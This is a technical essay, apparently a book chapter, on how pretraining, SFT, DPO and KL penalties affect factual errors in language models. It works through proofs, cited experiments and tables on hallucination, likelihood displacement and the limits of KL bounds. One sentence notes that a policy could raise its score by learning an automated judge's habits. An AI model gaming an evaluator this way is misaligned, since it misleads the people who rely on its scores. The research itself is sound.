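A model can also get a birthday wrong when the training text mentions it only once, in an obituary. No false date is especially common in the text, but the model has little basis for choosing among 365 dates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to errors on such facts even if the training text contains no errors.

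Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution p and half are false statements drawn evenly from E. The base model, written p̂, can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Let err be the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_iiv the share of test items it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). Then

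$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the probability of A under the model and its probability under the training distribution, where A is the set of statements that pass the threshold.

The proof is short. Each half of the test has a weight of one half, so

$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}=p(V\setminus A)+\frac{|E\cap A|}{|E|}$$

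The model gives every false statement in A a probability above 1/|E|, so the last term is at most p̂(E ∩ A). The first term, the training probability of valid statements that the model rejects, is at most δ plus the model's probability for everything outside A. That probability is p̂(E \ A) plus the probability of the valid statements outside A, which is at most |V|/|E| because each has probability at most 1/|E|. The terms therefore sum to at most err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the bound.

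Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Pretraining also tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could reduce its training loss by scaling the probability of everything in A up or down. So if the model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, err_iiv is near one half and almost every birthday it states is wrong.

To estimate how many facts are in this position, Kalai and colleagues count those that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The formal guarantee subtracts a term for limited data, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is then about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million. The argument builds on a theorem in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language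 Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or abstention. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of the earlier bound gives no guarantee when the training corpus is too large compared with the number of plausible unseen statements.

The bound applies to base models. A later model can avoid these errors by abstaining, but this moves it away from the calibrated distribution that pretraining produced. Suppose that, when asked for an obscure birthday, the reference model outputs "I don't know" 5% of the time and a random date otherwise. If every date earns the same reward and the KL coefficient is 0.1, abstaining must earn 0.1 × ln 19, or about 0.29, more reward than guessing to become equally likely.

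Common tests reward guessing instead. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". If a model were trained on such rewards, a penalty toward the reference would help preserve what little abstention the reference model had. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses nine points, so a random guess at a birthday scores on average almost nine points below abstention, far more than the 0.29 needed here.

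### Guessing taught by SFT

SFT can add errors that the base model did not make. If an example response contains a fact that the base model never learned, SFT trains the model to state it anyway. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects facts the model already knew. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times, varying the example questions in the prompt, and classified a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

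The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best score on a development set, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had barely reduced accuracy on separate test questions. After 50 passes, the model had memorised them all and its test accuracy was much lower. When the dataset contained only unknown facts, test accuracy was 37.5% at the early stopping point and 25.8% at the end. On questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The model was not trained to decline questions, so a change in how often it declined cannot explain the loss.

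Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general habit of giving answers its knowledge does not support. They found some harm even on kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data. In another run, half the dataset was facts unknown to the model, and they replaced the answers to these with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of them. Correct answers therefore fell from 43% to about 36% of all questions, while false ones fell from 57% to about 22%.

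In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) proposed that when a model doesn't know the answer, it falls back on the blind guess that would have worked best across the unfamiliar examples in its training. In one test they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, choosing the unfamiliar ones so that half had the answer B and half had C. The model drifted toward B and C on unfamiliar test questions but still favoured the right answer on familiar ones.

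The same thing happened in reinforcement learning. With a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong answer or abstention, the model guessed when it lacked the knowledge to answer. A random guess among four options averages −1.75, which is better than the −3 for abstaining. When the reward for abstention was 0, the model abstained instead.

A habit of guessing explains errors on unfamiliar questions better than it explains the loss of well-known facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, attribute most of that loss to interference between similar names. They taught models the countries of invented places, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. Both sets were equally unknown, so a learned habit of guessing should have done similar harm with both. But after a million new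 facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes.

A KL penalty toward the SFT model protects these errors too, but a penalty toward an earlier model can prevent them. Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B for one pass on known facts and froze a copy. They then taught the model a mixture of known and unknown facts while penalising forward KL from that copy. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 2 percentage points from its peak, compared with about 15 without the penalty. The model learned the new facts almost as well as it did without the penalty. Penalising changes to the weights instead did not give the same protection. Unlike in ordinary RLHF, the reference model in this experiment came from before the harmful training.

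### Matching SFT to what the base model knows

Another approach is to remove unknown facts from the SFT data, which gives later training a better reference model. In August 2026, Becker and colleagues compared several ways to do this, using Qwen3-4B-Base and 3,468 English prompts and responses from OpenAssistant, a crowd-sourced dataset. All but one of the methods used another language model to rewrite the data.

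- FLAME, an existing method, replaces the human response with one written by the base model whenever a prompt calls for factual knowledge.
- UNIT_cut, also an existing method, removes claims to which the base model gives a low probability.
- Evidence Rewrite starts from the base model's own response and keeps only claims that Wikipedia supports.
- Recall Rewrite starts from the human response and keeps only claims that the base model can recall.

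To test recall, Becker and colleagues generated five questions about each claim and sampled two answers to each from the base model. They kept a claim if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims passed.

They then asked each fine-tuned model for information on 500 varied subjects from the WildHalu benchmark and for biographies of 500 people. They checked the claims in its answers against web pages or Wikipedia.

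| SFT data | WildHalu claims supported | Biography claims supported | Biographies refused | Supported biography claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 76.6% | 36.0% | 4 | 5,061 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 34.0% | 6 | 5,066 |
| UNIT_cut | 81.2% | 45.1% | 3 | 5,043 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 42.3% | 6 | 3,663 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 56.2% | 252 | 2,561 |

Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims, but it refused half the biographies. Its unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, and its supported claims fell by half. Its FActScore on biographies rose from 34.1% to 76.4%, but this version of the score counts a refusal as fully supported. Excluding refusals, the average is about 52%, and the remaining biographies were probably easier. UNIT_cut is better evidence that accuracy can improve without more abstention, because it produced almost as many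 supported claims as ordinary SFT and about a third fewer unsupported ones.

Another experiment held the number of ordinary responses and refusals in the training data fixed and changed only the share of factual claims that were within the base model's knowledge. When all were known, 51.8% of biography claims were supported, compared with 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. A dataset with half known claims was therefore hardly better than one with none, at least for this model. The responses with fewer known claims were also shorter, which the researchers did not control for.

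Matching the training data to the base model's knowledge does little to correct myths. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the base model may hold false beliefs, which its responses can carry into the training data. On TruthfulQA, Recall Rewrite scored 55.5%, ordinary SFT 54.4% and FLAME 54.2%.

Later training can still reduce errors from SFT. Becker and colleagues found that the supported share of OLMo 3's biography claims rose from 30.7% after SFT to 51.8% after preference training and RLVR, but refusals also rose, from 9 to 229 out of 500. On WildHalu, where refusals stayed below 30, the supported share barely changed, from 77.9% to 78.5%.

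### When staying close prevents more errors

A KL penalty can also protect a true answer from a bad reward. The table shows invented cases at β = 0.1. A negative number in the third column means the false answer gets a higher reward.

| Question | Reference odds, true to false | Reward advantage of the truth | Odds under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact, poor reward | 9 to 1 | −0.1 | 3.3 to 1 |
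| Common myth, weak reward | 1 to 7 | +0.1 | 0.4 to 1 |
| Common myth, strong reward | 1 to 7 | +0.3 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Obscure fact, poor reward | 1.2 to 1 | −0.1 | 0.4 to 1 |

When the reference model and the reward favour different answers, the optimal KL-regularized policy favours the reference model's answer if β times the size of the reference model's log-odds between the two is larger than the difference in reward. Staying close to the reference model prevents more errors than it keeps if the reference model is right in more than half of the disagreements where the policy favours its answer.

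Suppose the reference model favours the true answer on 80 of 100 questions, and the reward favours it on 70. A penalty strong enough to settle every disagreement in the reference model's favour would produce 10 more correct answers than following the reward alone. If the reward favoured the true answer on 90 questions, the same penalty would produce 10 fewer. A weaker penalty preserves the reference model's preference only where its confidence is high relative to the reward difference. This helps if confidence is a good guide to accuracy, as it often is for well-known facts. On myths, the reference model is confident and wrong, so even a weaker penalty can preserve its errors.

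The reward also has a good chance of being correct about myths, because raters can look them up. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so the reward must sometimes be strong enough to overcome the reference model's tendency to repeat them.

Obscure facts are harder to preserve because the reference model has little preference for the true answer, and the reward may be poor too. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5 and another on responses from Llama 2 7B, the base model they were fine-tuning. Only the first greatly overrated answers about unfamiliar subjects. They then ran reinforcement learning with each reward model, starting from the same SFT model with otherwise identical training settings. The resulting policies produced about the same number of true claims, but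 the one trained with the first reward model produced many more false ones.

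## Does direct preference optimization keep a model close to its reference?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred by a rater and one rejected. It needs no separate reward model, and the policy generates no responses during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the loss from the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as "implicitly integrated" through the reference model. The reference model appears in the loss, but training never computes the divergence, and a policy can reach a low loss while moving far from the reference.

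### Where the KL penalty goes

The optimal KL-regularized policy is the reference distribution multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

Rafailov and colleagues then assume the Bradley–Terry model of raters, in which the probability of preferring response y_w to response y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term with Z, which nobody can compute, cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of π*, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's actual choice, gives the loss for one pair:

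$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big]\Big)$$

We call the quantity in square brackets the gap. An explicit KL penalty averages the log-ratio over everything the policy might write. DPO subtracts the log-ratio of one given response from that of another, so if both fall by the same amount, the difference doesn't change.

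β multiplies the gap and nothing else. Each training step on a pair contains the factor σ(−β × gap), which starts at 0.5. Once the gap reaches 10 nats, the factor is 0.27 if β is 0.1 and 0.007 if β is 0.5, so a larger β makes training on that pair fade out sooner. If raters chose y_w 75% of the time, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of ln 3/β, or 11 nats at β = 0.1. But a dataset that records a single verdict on each pair has no such resting point. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of β.

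DPO still produces an optimal KL-regularized policy, but this is a weak guarantee because any policy π is optimal for the reward β ln(π/π_ref). Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this for a family of divergences in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. A policy can therefore be optimal for its own implicit reward at any distance from the reference. The guarantee is useful only if that implicit reward matches the raters' preferences, including on responses that nobody compared. If enough comparisons linked every possible response and the policy could fit them all, DPO would reach the same optimum as RLHF. With one pair per prompt, the data constrain the difference in implicit reward between those two responses and little else.

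### Both responses can lose probability

Return to the treaty question, where the reference model gives the right date with probability 0.60 and a particular wrong date with probability 0.25. Suppose a rater prefers the right date. After training, the policy gives the right date with probability 0.30 and the wrong one with probability 0.01. At β = 0.1,

$$\text{gap}=\ln\frac{0.30}{0.60}-\ln\frac{0.01}{0.25}=-0.693+3.219=2.526$$

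$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma(0.2526)=0.575,\quad\text{down from }-\ln\sigma(0)=0.693$$

The loss fell although the preferred answer became half as likely. The combined probability of the two dates fell by 0.54, and the loss does not depend on which other outputs gained that probability. The table compares three policies with the same gap.

| | Right date | Rejected date | "I don't know" | Another wrong date | DPO loss | KL from reference (nats) |
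|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.149 | 0.001 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Right date gains | 0.823 | 0.027 | 0.149 | 0.001 | 0.575 | 0.20 |
| Abstention gains | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.689 | 0.001 | 0.575 | 0.81 |
| A new error gains | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.149 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 3.16 |

An explicit penalty with β = 0.1 would subtract 0.02, 0.08 and 0.32 from the rewards of these policies, and so favour the first. The DPO loss is the same for all three. In the last row, the model has learned to avoid one wrong date but now usually gives another, which the reference model gave only one time in a thousand.

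The outcome depends on how the network's weights connect responses, because all responses share those weights and pushing two apart also changes the scores of others. If every response had its own independent score, a DPO step would raise the preferred response's score, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the rest unchanged. The preferred response would always become more likely, and at the loss in the table the right date would have a probability of about 0.91.

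### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred response's probability. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses that are just as good, such as "yes" in place of "Yes", and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

To find the cause in the simplest case, they ran DPO on a single prompt that asks the model whether it agrees with a statement, with one-token answers. The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every setting they report. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", moved toward "Maybe", "No" and "Never". The same thing happened with IPO, a variant of DPO whose loss aims for a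 limited gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so limiting the gap doesn't by itself prevent displacement.

In their explanation, the network turns the text so far into a vector, and a token's score is the dot product of that vector with the token's own vector. A DPO step moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Every other token's score rises or falls according to how well its vector lines up with that difference.

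In an extreme case, a single number represents each token on a scale from negative to affirmative, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes it in the direction of the difference between them, which is +1, toward the affirmative end. The scores then change by −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but only the score for "Yes" rises. If a model represented years along a line in a similar way, training it to prefer 1919 to 1918 could make 1920 more likely than either, though this is an extrapolation from experiments on agreement and refusal.

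For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure the risk with a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the text vectors at each position in the preferred and rejected responses. Then

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and such pairs cause the most displacement. This is awkward for teaching facts, because two biographies that differ in one date isolate the error for a human reader, but the model is likely to represent them almost identically.

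Displacement also damaged a trained behaviour. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a test set of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop, and worked better than the usual remedy of adding an SFT term that directly rewards the preferred response.

### The squeezing effect

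Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a complementary account of what happens when training lowers the probability of a response the model was already unlikely to give. They call this the squeezing effect.

After the preferred and rejected responses diverge, training at each position in the rejected response only makes the rejected token less likely, because the preferred response has different preceding text. A step of size η lowers the rejected token's score by η(1 − p), where p is its probability, and raises every other token's score by η times that token's probability. The scores of tokens that were already likely therefore rise most. Suppose the candidates are A at 0.70, B at 0.25 and the rejected token C at 0.05. One large step, with η = 2, changes these probabilities to 0.87, 0.13 and 0.002. A gains 0.17, about 0.05 from C and 0.12 from B, which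 loses about half its probability even though it wasn't the rejected token.

If B is the true answer, the model now gives it half as often, although no rater rejected it. Squeezing tends to strengthen whichever answer was already most likely, even if it is a myth. The factor σ(−β × gap) can limit this effect because it shrinks when the model already ranks a pair correctly, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, argues that it often fails to suppress noisy updates from rejected responses that were implausible to begin with.

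*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* uses squeezing to explain why running DPO for too long makes even the desired responses less likely. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that rejected responses have an effect resembling regularization early in DPO and only later shape the model's final behavior on unfamiliar outputs. The length of a DPO run may therefore affect how close the policy stays to its reference more than β does.

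Ren and Sutherland also offer what they call a hypothetical explanation of certain hallucinations. When a model learns a response to one question, related responses also become more likely, including responses to other questions. During SFT, the probability of answering question A with the training response to question B kept rising, so a model could answer A with a fact that is true of B. They also describe models that keep repeating similar simple phrases, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) links to squeezing under DPO. Both effects could plausibly lead a fine-tuned model to make false statements, but the rise in the probability of misplaced answers is not a measurement of the hallucination rate.

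### Why Huang and colleagues want a stronger penalty

Displacement and squeezing arise from how training updates a network, but Huang and colleagues identify a statistical problem that would remain even if training found the exact optimum. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons between responses that the reference model wrote, a setting known as offline alignment. A response that the reference model gives once in 1,000 attempts will rarely appear in such data, so there is little basis for estimating its implicit reward.

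A good penalty would grow in line with that uncertainty, and KL grows far too slowly. Making a one-in-1,000 response certain produces a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. For a one-in-a-million response the figure is 13.8, only twice as much, although the data on it are a thousand times thinner. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself where KL averages its logarithm:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\Big)^2$$

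This comes to about 500 for the first response and 500,000 for the second. Huang and colleagues prove that when a reward learned from the reference model's responses is applied to another policy's responses, its error grows at most with the square root of one plus the chi-squared divergence. Limiting this divergence therefore limits the reward's error on the responses the policy produces.

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) changes one line of DPO. Writing z for the ratio π/π_ref, it replaces ln z in the loss with z + ln z and clips extreme differences between the two responses. It keeps the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can set a response's probability to exactly zero, and the reward can then no longer be derived from the policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the combined chi-squared and KL penalty lets a response's probability rise by a factor of at most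 about 1 + 1/β, or 11, compared with about 22,000 under KL alone.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses. The reference model gives a decent response, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses have a probability of 0.05 each, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The fourth response is common and also has a reward of 0. If neither rare response appears in ten comparisons, the data cannot show which is the good one, and the learner may guess wrong. If it does, DPO at β = 0.1 would give the bad rare response 94% of the time and the decent one only 6%. χPO would give the bad rare response 26% of the time and the decent one 72%. DPO makes every response in its training data less likely in this example, so bad extrapolation is another possible explanation for likelihood displacement. Adding an SFT term to DPO does not fix the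 problem here.

A larger β would also restrain DPO here, but it would then learn less from the informative comparisons. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which no value of β works well. They assume that raters' choices reflect the true reward, so χPO does not protect against raters who prefer confident false dates. Its tighter limit on probability ratios also makes it harder to promote a true answer that the reference model almost never gives.

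### What DPO did to biographies

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured claims directly. They trained Llama 2 70B with a standard recipe and then with one designed to protect facts. The standard recipe used SFT on 3,200 human-written responses from OpenAssistant, followed by DPO on pairs of responses that the SFT model had itself generated and scored for instruction following. They checked biographies of 183 people using FActScore without its usual penalty for short answers.

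| Model | Claims supported (FActScore) | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with five examples in the prompt | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Standard SFT | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Standard SFT, then standard DPO | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Standard SFT, then DPO on factuality pairs only | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| FLAME | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |

SFT caused most of the drop in the share of claims that were supported, and DPO lowered it slightly further. But DPO also raised the number of true claims by 17%, which would be unlikely if the model had lost its facts. Its biographies were 22% longer and contained 31% more false claims. Detailed answers got higher instruction-following scores, and the model added detail beyond its knowledge. On a set of 241 fact-based instructions, standard DPO raised the supported share from 38.6% to 41.6%, but false claims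 per answer also rose, from 29.0 to 34.6.

FLAME changes the data for both SFT and DPO. It uses the base model's own responses to factual prompts in SFT, then adds DPO pairs made of the most and least accurate of several responses from the SFT model, as judged by an automated fact-checker with access to retrieved documents. The final model matched the standard one at following instructions, with a win rate of 51.2%, and made 6.5 fewer false claims per biography. It still made twice as many false claims as the base model, partly because it wrote more.

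In a pilot study by Lin, Gao and colleagues, DPO made Llama 2 7B less factual even though the preferred responses were more accurate than the rejected ones. The preferred responses were biographies the base model wrote with retrieved documents, which raised its FActScore from 39.1% to 55.4%, and the rejected ones were biographies the model wrote without them. DPO lowered the model's score without documents from 35.7% after SFT to 23.5%, and raised the number of false claims per biography from 23.7 to 34.9. The likely cause, as in SFT on unknown facts, is that the retrieved documents contained facts the model didn't have. When the model wrote both responses in each pair without documents and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred, the score rose from 37.9% to 41.6%.

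### A small divergence on one task

These experiments do not show how far a DPO policy has moved from its reference when it starts to fail. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured both divergence and accuracy, but on structured tasks about company filings rather than factual recall. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B by adjusting only a small set of added weights, equal to 0.034% of the total. The loss combined a form of DPO that averages log-ratios over the length of each response with an SFT term to keep the preferred response's probability from falling. Most of the 549 training pairs contrasted long analytical answers with shortened versions that lacked the numbers and dates. The rest contrasted right and wrong choices of software tool.

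Yuan ran the training with eight random seeds and tested each model on 160 items per task.

| Task | Accuracy before DPO | Accuracy after DPO | Change (points) | Change in log-probability of the correct answer (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract company, section and date from a passage | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Write a structured call to a software tool | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −1.04 |
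| Assign a query to one of five categories | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −1.47 |

The mean KL divergence from the reference model was 0.082 nats per token at the end of training, compared with 0.42 for Ziegler and colleagues' looser target. However, Yuan measured the divergence only on correct answers to the extraction task, where accuracy barely changed. The divergence could be much higher on the categorisation task, where the model lost 30 points, so the result doesn't show that a model can lose that much at a divergence of 0.08.

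The SFT term kept the preferred responses in the training pairs close to their original probability, and the fall in the probability of rejected responses accounted for more than 96% of the gap. Accuracy still fell on other tasks, so preserving the probability of preferred responses is probably not enough to protect abilities that the pairs don't cover. Yuan did not train a version without the SFT term, so any part of the loss could have caused the drop in accuracy.

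On the extraction task, Yuan also tracked well-formed but wrong answers, which named a different company or section. The log-probability of these wrong answers fell by 0.34 to 0.47 nats per token, depending on the seed, compared with 0.10 to 0.23 for the correct answers. So the correct answers became less likely, but their lead over the wrong ones grew. Someone who measured only the probability of correct answers would have recorded a loss, although the model's answers were almost as accurate as before.

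### The same loss with better labels

If DPO's effect on facts depends mainly on which responses people prefer, correcting the preferences should help without any change to β. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven instruction-tuned models in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each response in a public preference dataset as factual or not, and added responses in which a language model had inserted errors. They then reversed the preference wherever raters had chosen a false response over a factual one.

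Their full method, F-DPO, also subtracts a margin λ from the gap when the preferred response is factual and the rejected one is not. They tested the swap alone, with the ordinary DPO loss, on five of the models. The table gives the share of responses that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before DPO | DPO, original labels | DPO, corrected labels | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
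| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |

With the original labels, DPO increased hallucination in four of these five models and in five of the seven overall. Correcting the labels reduced it to about the starting level or below in every model tested. The loss and its implicit KL constraint were the same in both columns, so the difference came from the labels.

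The sizes of these improvements are less certain than their direction. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so a policy could raise its score by learning the judge's habits, although the judge's scores correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample. The scores also reflect both how accurate and how appropriate a response is. In one example, the judge gave 1 out of 10 for factuality to a response that agreed to help break into encrypted communications, and 9 to a refusal. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of prompts, hallucination rates were low to begin with and the gains were small. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 1.7% before training to 3.0% after F-DPO.

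TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions provide a check that does not depend on the judge. Qwen2.5-14B chose the true answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

Chaduvula and colleagues set λ in F-DPO's margin to 100, so training on a pair with one true and one false response keeps at least half its maximum strength until the gap reaches 100 nats. Standard DPO falls below half strength as soon as the gap is positive. In four of the five models, the lowest hallucination rate therefore came from the loss that pushed hardest to move the model away from the reference model's odds between true and false responses.

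## How much can a rare fact change when average KL is small?

Most RLHF and RLVR code estimates the divergence from the reference model throughout training and reports an average, though DPO never computes it. A small average limits how much overall accuracy on the training prompts can change. The limit is much looser for any small group of those prompts, and there is no limit for prompts outside the training set.

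### What a small average guarantees

Pinsker's inequality converts a KL divergence into a limit on changes in probability. In a form equivalent to the one in *Generalised Pinsker Inequalities* (2009), it holds for any event A:

$$|\pi(A)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)|\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

If A is the set of correct responses to a question, the left side is the change in the probability of a correct answer. The inequality also holds when both sides are averaged over prompts, because an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. So if the divergence averages 0.02 nats per response, accuracy on those prompts can change by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. The same bound holds for forward KL.

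This is a worst-case bound, and knowing the starting accuracy tightens it. If the reference model is right 90% of the time, a KL of 0.02 nats cannot lower the policy's accuracy below about 83.5%. We get that figure by numerically solving the KL formula for two outcomes, right and wrong. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes this method as always at least as tight as Pinsker's inequality.

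At larger divergences, Pinsker's limit exceeds 100 points. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality limits the change to √(1 − exp(−KL)), which is tighter than Pinsker's limit above 1.594 nats, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018). At 6 nats, the smaller of Ziegler and colleagues' two targets, it still allows a change of 99.9 points, so a divergence that large guarantees practically nothing about accuracy.

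The guarantee also applies only when the model samples its answers. Many benchmarks take the most likely answer instead, and when two answers are nearly tied, a very small KL divergence can change which one is more likely. If the reference model gives the right date with probability 0.51 and a wrong one with probability 0.49, swapping those probabilities produces a divergence of 0.0008 nats. A model with many such near-ties could lose much of its benchmark accuracy at a divergence far below 0.02.

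### Smaller groups of prompts

Suppose questions about treaties make up a share s of the prompts. Divergence is never negative, so in the worst case all of it falls on those questions, and their average is the overall average divided by s. The limit on their accuracy becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{2s}}$$

The table applies this to an overall average of 0.02 nats, using the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality where it is tighter.

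| Share of prompts in the group | Largest possible average KL within the group (nats) | Largest possible change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.02 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 32 |
| 1 in 50 | 1 | 71 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 93 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 100 |
| None | no limit | 100 |

The same reasoning applies when users ask different questions from those in training. If no kind of prompt is more than w times as common among users as among the training prompts, accuracy for users can change by at most √(w × KL/2). If users ask something that is absent from the training prompts, w is infinite and the inequality gives no limit. Because its weights are shared across prompts, the model might still behave much the same on these, but finding out requires experiments on KL and forgetting.

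The KL penalty can also miss changes in parts of the answer to a familiar prompt. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines the penalty as an average over the states that the policy's own responses reach, where a state is the text so far. Suppose a policy learns to answer history questions with a short summary and stops writing "The treaty was signed in". The estimate then no longer includes the model's predictions for the word after that phrase. If a user later asks for the date directly, the model might write the phrase again, and any change in those predictions could affect its answer.

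### The cost of reversing one fact

Suppose the reference model gives the right date of an obscure treaty with probability 0.9 and a wrong date with probability 0.1, and the trained policy has these the other way round. The divergence on that question is

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9}+0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}=0.8\ln 9=1.76\text{ nats}$$

This is large for a single token but small in an average. If the date appears in a 500-token response and nothing else changes, the average is 0.0035 nats per token, less than a twentieth of the 0.082 that Yuan measured after DPO. If one training prompt in a thousand asks for the date, the average over all prompts is 0.0018 nats per response. An average of 0.02 nats per response could therefore include eleven such reversals, each on a question with that frequency. Accuracy over all prompts would fall by less than one percentage point, but accuracy on a test of those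 eleven facts would fall from 90% to 10%.

Someone watching the average KL during training would be unlikely to notice one reversed fact. If the estimated log-ratio varies between responses with a standard deviation of 1 nat, it would take about 320,000 responses to bring the standard error of the average down to the 0.0018 nats that the reversed fact adds. A batch of 256 prompts has only a 23% chance of containing the question about that fact.

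Rarity alone does not make the reversal more favourable under the penalised objective. Halving how often a question comes up halves its contribution to both the average penalty and the average reward, so the best policy for that question stays the same. But one set of weights serves every prompt, so an update that raises reward on other prompts can reverse the date as a side effect. At β = 0.1, the reversal adds about 0.00018 to the average penalty. The update still improves the objective if the gain in average reward from other prompts exceeds that penalty plus any reward lost on the treaty question. A slight improvement in style on common prompts could easily produce a gain that large.

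### Forgetting an unlikely answer

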